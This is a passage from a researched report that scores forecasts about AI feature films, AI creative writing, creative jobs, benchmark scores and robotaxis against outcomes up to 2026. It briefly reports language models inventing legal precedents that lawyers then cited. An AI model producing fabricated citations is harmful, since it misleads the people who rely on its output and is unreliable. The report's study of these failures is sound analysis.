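|---|---|---|---|
| *Window Seat* | 2023 | Not stated | $100 |
| *Dreams of Violets* | Tribeca Festival, 2026 | Two months | Under $2,000 |
| *The Cully Hill Boys* | August 2026 | Four weeks | $2 million |
| *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | Chinese cinemas, October 2026 | Nearly 100 people, over two years | $1.5 million |
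| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | Los Angeles cinemas, December 2026 | 31 people, one year | Not stated |

The details of the first two films come from publicity (WBOC's *The first completely AI photoreal live-action passing feature film* and Fountain 0's *"Dreams of Violets" to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*), so they deserve some caution. *The Cully Hill Boys* is a 110-minute comedy from the start-up Higgsfield AI, which spent half the film's budget on running the models. Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026) described the writing, by a human screenwriter, as the film's strongest feature. People also provided the voices and music for *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters*.

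Russo was right if he meant that people could use AI to make all the pictures in a feature film, and *Window Seat* suggests this was possible in the year he spoke. But nobody offered a good film made to order for one viewer by April 2025 or by late 2026, so he was too optimistic if he meant that. The reports quote him on both, but his example of Marilyn Monroe suggests he meant the second.

Katzenberg's forecast implies a limit of 250 person-years, which is 10 percent of the 2,500 his old method took. *Sanxingdui* took about 200 if everyone worked on it throughout. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* took about 31, or nearer 47 after allowing for the 60-hour weeks that its director, Zack London, describes. Both are under the limit, but neither is plausibly the "world-class" film Katzenberg specified.

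*Sanxingdui* took about $180,000 in its first four days. It filled 1.1 percent of seats on its opening day, roughly one viewer per screening, and reviewers complained that characters' appearance changed, lips did not match the words and the story was disjointed (City News Service's *China's First Fully AI-Made Cinema Feature Draws Sparse Audiences*). The film also had no stars and opened in a quiet period, so its technical faults may not be the only reason it failed. Chinese viewers readily watched AI video when it was short and free. UA.News' *China releases first film fully created by AI* reports more than 200 billion views of AI short dramas on one platform in September.

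A small crew does not prove that AI saved labour either. City News Service compares *Sanxingdui* with *Niu Lai*, a crudely animated film. A mother and son made *Niu Lai* over five years for less than 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), which is at most 10 person-years of work. It earned 64 million yuan, over 50 times what *Sanxingdui* had earned in those four days.

Another planned film, *Critterz*, missed its date for a commercial reason. The cartoon was meant to show off OpenAI's video tools, and its makers had planned to present it at the Cannes festival in May 2026. Bloomberg's *AI Film 'Critterz' Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, and the makers moved the release to early 2027. As with Cruise, a forecast about a particular product could fail because a company withdrew, even while rivals' technology improved.

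In 2025 Elon Musk also forecast that Grok, his company's AI system, would make a film that was "at least watchable" by the end of 2026 and really good ones in 2027 (PC Gamer's *Elon Musk's AI-fuelled fever dream gets even hotter*). He later promised a full-length, historically accurate version of the *Odyssey* by the end of 2026 (Variety India, 2026). It is easier to check whether a full-length film has appeared than whether a film is "watchable", which is a matter of taste.

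### Blind tests and the sameness of machine writing

Box office figures and web counts reflect price, fame and prejudice against machines as well as quality. Blind tests remove some of these other influences by hiding who made the work.

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) gave 1,634 people ten poems each. Five were by a famous poet, and the rest were imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. The researchers used the first poems the program produced, without selecting the best. Readers correctly judged whether a person or the program had written a poem 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, readers who did not know the source rated the imitations higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Most participants did not regularly read poetry, and the researchers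 suspect that they preferred the imitations because they were easier to understand.

Expert readers were more demanding in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon. Writers from leading postgraduate programmes and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. The 159 readers, some of them experts, compared the passages in pairs. When the models were given only instructions and examples, experts strongly preferred the human writing (an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality, where 1 means no preference). After the team trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, experts preferred its passages (1.87).

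Both studies used short texts that imitated other writers' styles. They support Sequoia's 2025 entry for text and suggest that its 2030 entry is achievable for about a page of prose. Neither tested a whole novel, in which a writer has to sustain a plot and characters.

In 2024, Alexander ran a large informal test of AI pictures on his blog. About 11,000 people judged whether each of 50 images was made by a human or by AI, and the median score was 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. He had chosen the images and left out obvious AI work, so the test shows how good selected AI pictures can be but little about typical ones.

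One poem does not show whether the next thousand will resemble it. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser tested how AI ideas affect both the quality of stories and their similarity to each other. They asked 293 people to write very short stories, some without help and others with either one idea or up to five ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories with AI ideas as more novel and enjoyable on average, especially when the writer was less creative. But those stories were also more similar to each other.

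The same stylistic habits are spreading across the web. Pew Research Center compared English-language pages collected in January 2023 and January 2026. Words that AI models use especially often, such as "delve" and "testament", rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words, and em dashes rose from about 6 to 11. These counts cover all the pages in each sample, so they don't depend on the detector's accuracy. However, they only measure style, and pages that use the same words can still differ in content.

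### Creative jobs and pay

Katzenberg's forecast implied that studios would need far fewer animators. In December 2024, CISAC, the international body for societies that collect authors' royalties, forecast that 24 percent of music creators' revenue and 21 percent of audiovisual creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. It is too early to score that forecast.

Evidence from British job advertisements seems more hopeful. In *Demand for Creativity and AI Skills in the Post-ChatGPT Labour Market*, Wang, Baksy and colleagues (2025) analysed 168 million postings from 2016 to 2024. They grouped the postings by occupation and local area, and used a language-processing program to find those that asked for creativity or AI skills. Demand for both rose after ChatGPT's release. Groups with more demand for AI skills also tended to have more demand for creativity, and this link grew stronger, particularly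 for highly skilled jobs in places with many creative firms. Three of the researchers, Bakhshi, Siepel and Wang, conclude in *What UK Job Postings Reveal About the Changing Demand for Creativity Skills* that technological change has so far strengthened demand for creativity.

This evidence shows which skills employers ask for, not how many creative jobs there are. For example, if advertisements for illustrators fell from 1,000 to 500 while the share that listed creativity as a requirement rose from 40 to 60 percent, the number listing it would still fall from 400 to 300. Employers may also have begun to write advertisements with ChatGPT, which could add words like "creative" to the descriptions of jobs that had not changed.

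Studies of freelancers found losses of work soon after the tools appeared. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative AI on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared freelancers on Upwork in writing-related work with those in less affected fields. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) counted job advertisements on a large freelance platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding had fallen by 21 percent relative to manual-intensive work. Image generators led to a 17 percent fall in advertisements for graphic design and 3D modelling.

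Freelancers often sell single short pieces, the work a client can most easily replace with a prompt. An employed writer also interviews people, agrees on changes and takes responsibility for the result. This difference would explain why freelance advertisements fell quickly while the Chicago Fed's figures showed slight growth in the number of American writers and authors. These studies cover the first years of the technology, and none shows a loss near the 90 percent that Katzenberg expected in animated filmmaking.

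### Whether imitation counts as creativity

A critic could say that none of this shows machines doing creative work. Wang and colleagues define creativity as the ability to intentionally generate new and useful ideas, and argue that current systems lack autonomous judgement and genuine creative intent. They add that AI has arguably produced no fundamentally new ideas, and that people still have to interpret and evaluate its output.

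Most of the forecasts, however, were about output. The surveyed researchers were asked about essays that would earn high grades and songs good enough for the Top 40, and Sequoia's forecast was about final drafts. Even Boden's definition of creativity, which Frey and Osborne used, requires only that an idea be novel and valuable. If machines write poems people like, a prediction that they would not is wrong even if the poems lack intent. If creativity requires intent by definition, and machines have none, then the claim that machines will not be creative is not a prediction about what they will produce.

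The point about evaluation is harder to dismiss, because it affects how much of the output to credit to the machine. Alexander's bet allowed ten attempts at each picture, and a person had to recognise the one that worked. London's team spent a year shaping its film. A forecast that machines would produce such work alone would be wrong for the AI feature films with known human contributions, even though a model generated every image. The first-draft poems in Porter and Machery's study can be credited to the machine more clearly, since nobody picked out the good ones.

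Whether AI can produce original writing also remains an open question. A model that imitates 50 authors well may not be able to write in a style that later authors want to imitate, and blind tests against existing work cannot detect that ability. Few of the dated forecasts included it as a criterion, and most paid creative work doesn't require it.

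## Forecasts of test scores and of general AI progress, 2021 to 2026

A mathematics test has an answer key, so forecasts of test scores avoid most of the arguments about taste and audience that surround AI-generated films and songs. Scores also don't depend on customers, regulators or prices, so comparing them with forecasts shows whether forecasters misjudge capability itself. Since 2021, most forecasters have expected too little progress, but a few came close and some expected too much.

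### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who works on machine learning, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score that any AI system would have reached on each of four tests by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two are computer-vision tests, one of recognising actions in videos and the other of classifying small pictures altered to fool the program.

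Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results. A negative error is an undershoot.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 points |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 points |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 points |

The best MATH score was 6.9 percent when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to reach 52 percent in June 2025, but it reached about that level roughly three years earlier. Steinhardt had found even their forecast surprisingly bold.

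The forecasters also gave a range for each of the four scores, which they thought had a 90 percent chance of containing the result. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside their ranges. If the ranges were well calibrated and the tests independent, two or more misses out of four would happen only about 5 percent of the time. But the tests were not independent, since better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU.

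Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, and the average prize was only about $20 per question. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which could enter any range. Samotsvety gave only about a 25 percent chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3 percent in 2026, four years later.

The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google published the 50.3 percent result, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous best was about 7 percent, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. The 21 percent forecast for June 2023 would still have been far too low, because the best score by then was 69.6 percent.

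Forecasters overestimated progress only on the altered pictures, which test whether a program keeps working when someone tries to make it fail. This test comes closer to measuring reliability than the other three. The error was small, though, and the result was within the range forecasters thought possible.

### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He looked at the overall trend, listed improvements that developers might make, such as training on more mathematical text, and guessed how many points each would add. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result, 86.4 percent, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than him.

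Hypermind's forecasters did worse, although they had an extra month of information. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5 percent. Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing systems would already give 74.2 percent. The final result was again far outside their range.

The developers of a system may know its score long before the public does. On the MMLU question, outside forecasters were partly guessing at a result that a laboratory had already measured. One participant wrote that he had stayed out of that question because he learned GPT-4's score many months before its release.

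### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people forecast, ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. Among other things, it asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to this result and to the scores on three tests:

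| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Mean | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but both forecast the olympiad result badly. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 percent received a Brier penalty of 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6 percent received 0.84. The 2025 systems all failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. A year later several systems had perfect scores, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

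The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The climate forecasts depended on companies building and paying for large plants, while one good program is enough to raise a test score.

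### Expert forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

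A reader commented on the post that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems, and only two of GPT-5.2's five had not been solved by any model before. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 12 to 62 percent. The jump is therefore weaker evidence of rapid progress than it looks, but the forecast for 2026 was still too low, because the question counts the best score reached.

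In spring 2026 the panel forecast a firmer measure. The research organisation METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before an AI system's success rate drops below 80 percent. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, so most of the growth expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

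The same experts expected general AI much later. They gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists and, if that happened, a median year of 2050. To qualify, a system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The 2050 date falls between AI Impacts' latest dates for all tasks and for all occupations.

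Panel questions can also be hard to interpret. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* criticises the institute for reporting the answers to one question as probabilities, when the question asked what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios. Someone sure that 30 percent will choose the slow scenario and someone barely confident of it would both answer 30.

### Forecasts that expected too much

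In April 2025 a group including the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. In February 2026 the two graded its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The authors had said the scenario was faster than their own median expectation, so a shortfall was likely.

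AI 2027 predicted that AI systems would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025. The score was 82 percent at the end of September, which *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) calls remarkably close. But the forecast looked only a few months ahead, so a near miss shows little skill. Some of the test's problems are faulty, which may have lowered scores.

AI companies' revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario, according to a reply by one of the graders on the blog Second Thoughts.

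Kokotajlo had also made earlier forecasts, in a 2021 essay about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting most of it right and lists misses in both directions. He expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

Metaculus's median date for "weakly general AI", meaning one system that passes several set tests, moved from 2027 to 2028 between 2025 and 2026. This is weak evidence that progress was disappointing, because the median can move later just because time passes without the event. If a forecaster in 2025 thought that the chance of the event still not having happened would halve every two years, their median date would be 2027. If a year then passed without the event and they learned nothing else, their median would be 2028.

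### Why practical use can lag behind a score

A survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media, covered both test scores and effects outside the laboratory. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were unusually optimistic about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025:

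| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
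| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on two of the five tests, guessed too low on two and too high on one. Some had expected laboratories to withhold high hacking scores, which may explain part of the error on Cybench.

Even a correct forecast of a test score is limited evidence of how well an AI system will perform in real use. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy, with quick feedback and few things happening at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Companies can also train their models specifically to do well on a popular test, and the gain may not carry over to other work.

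Arithmetic adds another reason. A test gives credit for each correct answer, but a job may fail because of one bad step. If a job has 20 steps, and mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, then:

chance of finishing = (success rate per step)²⁰

If a system gets each step of a 20-step task right 50 percent of the time, its chance of finishing is about one in a million. At 90 percent per step, the chance is still only 12 percent, even though a rise from 50 to 90 on a test would look like a large improvement. Going from 90 to 99 percent adds nine points to the score but raises the chance of finishing to 82 percent. Practical use can therefore arrive late and suddenly, after the score has almost stopped rising. People who check each step can make a weaker system useful sooner.

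Revenue is an exception to the idea that use always lags. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and Epoch AI estimates that the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. Customers bought AI services faster than some of AI's strongest believers expected, although sales figures do not measure how many whole jobs the software can do.

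### How forecasting methods compare

Brundage summarises two retrospective studies. Mullins (2012) found that technology forecasts did better over short periods than long ones, and that quantitative forecasts did better than qualitative ones. Armstrong and colleagues (2014) found that AI forecasts based on a model generally beat those based on intuition. These comparisons rank the methods but do not show that the better ones were accurate. Forecasters also tend to use numbers for things that people already measure, and those things may be easier to predict.

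FRI's tournament allows a more direct comparison, across 38 questions on AI, climate, weapons and other subjects:

- Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate as individuals. Neither did better than a rule that nothing would change, or a rule that current trends would continue.
- Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the third percentile.
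- Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation.

The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. On the AI questions, a no-change forecast would have been very inaccurate. The overall result supports trend extrapolation as a starting point, but does not show that it works best for AI.

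Yearly predictions by specialists are harder to assess. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) graded ten of its forecasts from the previous year as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20 percent without the partial hits and 70 percent with them, and the forecasters did the grading themselves. AI systems now forecast better than the public on general questions but worse than the best human forecasters, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

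Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted a group of specialists in 2020 and concluded that statistical methods seemed more promising than judgement, but that the two could usefully be combined. Steinhardt combined them in forecasts for 2023. The forecasts were good, but two results from one forecaster are not enough to show that the combined method is better.

### How the MATH trend misled in both directions

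A trend can mislead even when every data point is correct. A score cannot pass 100 percent, so a straight line must eventually fail. A common choice is an S-shaped curve, on which the odds grow by the same factor each year:

odds = share of answers right / share of answers wrong

The table applies this to MATH. The last score is the result of Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

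| Date | Best score | Odds | Yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 6.9% | 0.07 | |
| June 2022 | 50.3% | 1.01 | 20 times |
| June 2023 | 69.6% | 2.29 | 2.3 times |
| End of 2024 | 94.8% | 18.2 | 4 times |

In June 2022, someone who fitted this curve to the two available scores would have forecast about 95 percent for June 2023. The actual score was 69.6 percent, so the forecast would have been about 25 points too high. Someone who then switched to the slower growth of the latest year would have forecast 89 percent for the end of 2024. That was only about 6 points too low, but it implied more than twice as many wrong answers as the best system gave. Similarly, the growth rate of Waymo's rides up to March 2026 gave too high a forecast for September.

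Weeks after the June 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3 percent on MATH. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether to count this score, because the human contests ban calculators. Including it would make progress in 2023 look much faster.

A forecaster can allow for changes in the growth rate by giving a range that covers every rate seen so far. In June 2023, this method would have given a range of 89 to more than 99 percent for the end of 2024, and the result fell inside it. In June 2022, it would not have helped, because there had been only one growth rate so far.

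## Explanations for late driving and early generated content

A full explanation of a wrong forecast covers both why the event came when it did and why the forecaster expected something else. Most explanations of late driverless cars and early generated work cover only the timing of the event. Several also fit those two cases well but fail on less famous ones. Machines took longer to fold laundry than researchers expected, even though folding mistakes are not dangerous. Simon and Newell's forecast of when critics would admire computer music was decades too early. Brooks, who was sure that driverless taxis would be slow to arrive, predicted one kind of service about eight years later than it actually arrived.

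Company incentives help to explain why executives announced early dates, but not why the cars improved as slowly as they did.

### The failure rates that driving and writing allow

Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and its developers want to get to one every million. The number of times they must double the distance between mistakes is:

log₂(1,000,000 / 1,000) = log₂(1,000) ≈ 10

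If the distance a car drives between failures doubles every year, going from one failure per thousand miles to one per million takes about ten years. A car that drives a journalist around town without incident may be only at the start of that period. People in the United States have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, so one failure per million miles would be only about twice as good.

The rate of one doubling a year is only an assumption. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates that Tesla's driving software improved by about 0.6 doublings a year. On tests of programming, science and mathematics, the length of task that AI systems could handle doubled every two to six months. METR warns that the result for any single field is noisy. If these estimates are right, ten doublings would take almost 17 years at Tesla's rate and between 20 months and five years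 at the others. A developer with one mistake per 1,000 miles in 2016 could therefore have defended any date from about 2018 to 2033 for the tenth doubling. The arithmetic is a good reason to expect delay, but the range is too wide to predict how long the delay would be.

*TeraSim* (2025) tested Autoware, an open-source driving program, in about 6,000 runs in simulated traffic. Autoware crashed about once every 240 miles, even though the simulator told it exactly where everything was. The paper's figure for human drivers was one crash every 540,000 miles, so Autoware would have to double its distance between crashes about eleven times to match them. Commercial robotaxis use other software, so this result does not show how close Waymo or Cruise was to human performance.

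Someone who wants a poem or a picture can ask for several and keep the best. If one draft in five is usable, the chance that ten drafts include at least one usable one is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.107 ≈ 89%

A car gets one attempt at each left turn. If it completed one turn in five, its chance of completing ten in a row would be about one in ten million. The calculation for drafts assumes that somebody is willing to look through them and that they fail independently, because ten drafts are no better than one if the model makes the same mistake in all of them.

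This explains why people could use generated work as soon as some of it was good, but not why any of it became good. The Datatron computer of 1956 produced thousands of melodies an hour, and listeners could throw away as many as they liked. If one in 100,000 was worth hearing, someone who listened to ten had a 0.01 percent chance of hearing a good one.

Some text has to be reliable too, and generating it has caused more trouble. Brooks describes lawyers and judges whose documents cited precedents that a language model had made up. A lawyer has to check every citation, whereas a reader who dislikes a poem can ask for another. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* lists poor reliability as one reason AI systems had not taken over many tasks that take people less than an hour. The legal cases are better evidence for the reliability explanation than a comparison of cars with poems, because they show the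 same kind of model causing trouble at one writing task while succeeding at another.

### Stopping in place of crashing

By 2026 Waymo had beaten the target of one failure per million miles, if a failure means a crash with a reported injury. Waymo's data up to June 2026 show 0.67 such crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found a similar difference, with 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million driverless miles, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

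If a stop for remote assistance counts as a failure, Waymo's cars in California failed about every 206 miles. The distance between injury crashes is about 7,000 times longer, or 13 doublings. Waymo could start a taxi service before its cars could handle every situation alone, because a car could stop and get remote help. Anyone who assumed in 2018 that a taxi service needed cars that never got stuck would have predicted too late a start.

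Stopping can also be dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that when the Waymo was at fault, it had nearly always been too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, though it was not cleared for freeways, and it stopped in a lane. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

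### RAND's 275 million miles

Proving that driverless cars have a low death rate is a separate problem from achieving one. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads.

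They treated each mile as a trial with a small chance F of a death. The chance of n miles in a row without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. Now suppose the cars are exactly as deadly as people, so that F is 0.0000000109. A clean record becomes convincing at the 95 percent level when cars that bad would achieve it by luck only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

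A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. For such rare events, the number of failure-free miles needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would take about 4 million miles without one.

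A single death raises the distance required for the proof from 275 million miles to about 435 million, by the formula that Kalra and Paddock give for imperfect records. If the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others based estimates in the billions on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula above.

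The study's expectations have held up well. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison in which Waymo's injury-crash rate was already 80 percent below the human rate after 7.1 million miles. The comparison of death rates was still unsettled ten years after the study. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, so it probably passed 275 million in July. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit him. RAND's test counts such a death regardless of blame. The national death rate also covers rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis.

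Robotaxis must have been late because of their actual performance, or because of what companies and regulators thought of it. The difficulty of proving that they had a lower death rate than human drivers does not explain the delay, since Waymo and Cruise were both carrying passengers without drivers by 2022, before either could have proved this.

### Skills that people cannot describe

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave a driver's skill as an example. The economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox, and wrote in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) that our unspoken knowledge of how the world works often exceeds our explicit understanding of it. Programmers cannot write down rules that nobody can state, as Levy and Murnane argued about the left turn in 2004.

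People cannot explain how they write a good poem any better than how they judge a gap in traffic, so Polanyi's paradox implies that machines should master both late. Autor drew that conclusion in 2014, when he wrote that the challenges in tasks requiring adaptability, common sense and creativity "remain immense". The prediction was right about driving but wrong about creative work. Autor also described how to get around the paradox by building machines that infer the rules from human examples. Once machines can do that, the paradox gives no basis for predicting which task they will master first.

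Moravec's paradox does imply an order of difficulty. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement was difficult or impossible. In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, Brooks (2023) recalls helping him in 1979 to test a self-driving cart that took nine pictures, computed for fifteen minutes and then moved one metre. Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Our brains contain the results of a billion years of practice at sensing and moving, while deliberate reasoning is recent and shallow, so we notice the effort of algebra but not the effort of crossing a room.

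The paradox predates all the forecasts made since 2004 and fits many of them. Machines passed examinations and won mathematics medals earlier than forecast, while driving and laundry fell behind forecasts. The paradox fits the 1958 forecast badly, because it implies that composing, a difficult adult skill, should have been among the easier things to automate.

Moravec's paradox also leaves people free to decide which tasks count as easy or hard for machines. In 2013 Frey and Osborne listed perception and manipulation as a bottleneck, consistent with the paradox, but still put driving among the tasks that machines would soon take over. In mid-2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, Mitchell included conversation among the things people do without much thought that had turned out hardest for machines. The defence that typed conversation leaves out tone and gesture came only afterwards.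 The paradox was a prediction about robots, but people mostly applied it to the order of writing and driving after the fact.

The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng proposed nearly the opposite rule in 2016, in a remark that Mitchell quotes. He thought developers could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Most judgements in driving take less than a second, while a history essay takes much longer, so the rule suggests that driving should have been automated first. Ng may have been right about single judgements, but a car that makes one judgement a second at 25 miles per hour makes 144 million of them in a million miles, and at the target rate only one may be dangerously wrong.

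### Finished examples and rare accidents

The web holds an enormous number of published stories, each a finished example of what a language model should produce. Recordings of drives are also examples, but they mostly show ordinary driving, because the situations that matter most for safety hardly ever occur.

Google's cars covered about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries, according to Kalra and Paddock. American drivers average roughly one reported injury over the same distance. At that rate, a company would have to drive about 1.3 billion miles to record 1,000 injuries, nearly five times Waymo's total up to June 2026. Even then, the recordings would not show what would have happened if a driver had braked earlier.

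Many of Waymo's known failures involve uncommon situations, which fits this explanation. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. The explanation probably applies to laundry too, since the web has many pictures of folded shirts but few records of what fingers feel while folding them. In a related argument, Brooks says that developers of humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data.

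Data alone cannot explain why AI learned to write earlier than forecast, however. The web already held a vast amount of text in 2010, but no program could use it to write a decent essay. Developers also needed the transformer and far more computing power. Conversely, David Cope's program needed only a small set of good examples, Chopin's mazurkas, to write convincing mazurkas of its own.

Another problem is that the number of recorded miles clearly did not decide which company offered driverless rides first. Tesla can collect recordings from customers' cars, which far outnumber Waymo's 4,000 or so taxis, yet Waymo offered driverless rides years earlier. The two companies use different sensors and maps, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of recorded miles.

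Forecasters who thought about data also made errors. Frey and Osborne based their 2013 forecast on data, but for driving they relied on maps, which show where the road is but don't help much in predicting what a cyclist will do next.

### Judging progress from a demonstration

Mitchell blames overconfident forecasts of AI on four fallacies:

- People treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.
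- They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and that what is hard for people is hard for machines.
- They use words for human abilities to describe programs, and then believe the words. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, who called such names "wishful mnemonics" in 1976, suggested that a researcher with a routine called UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone was still convinced.
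- They assume that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't need a body.

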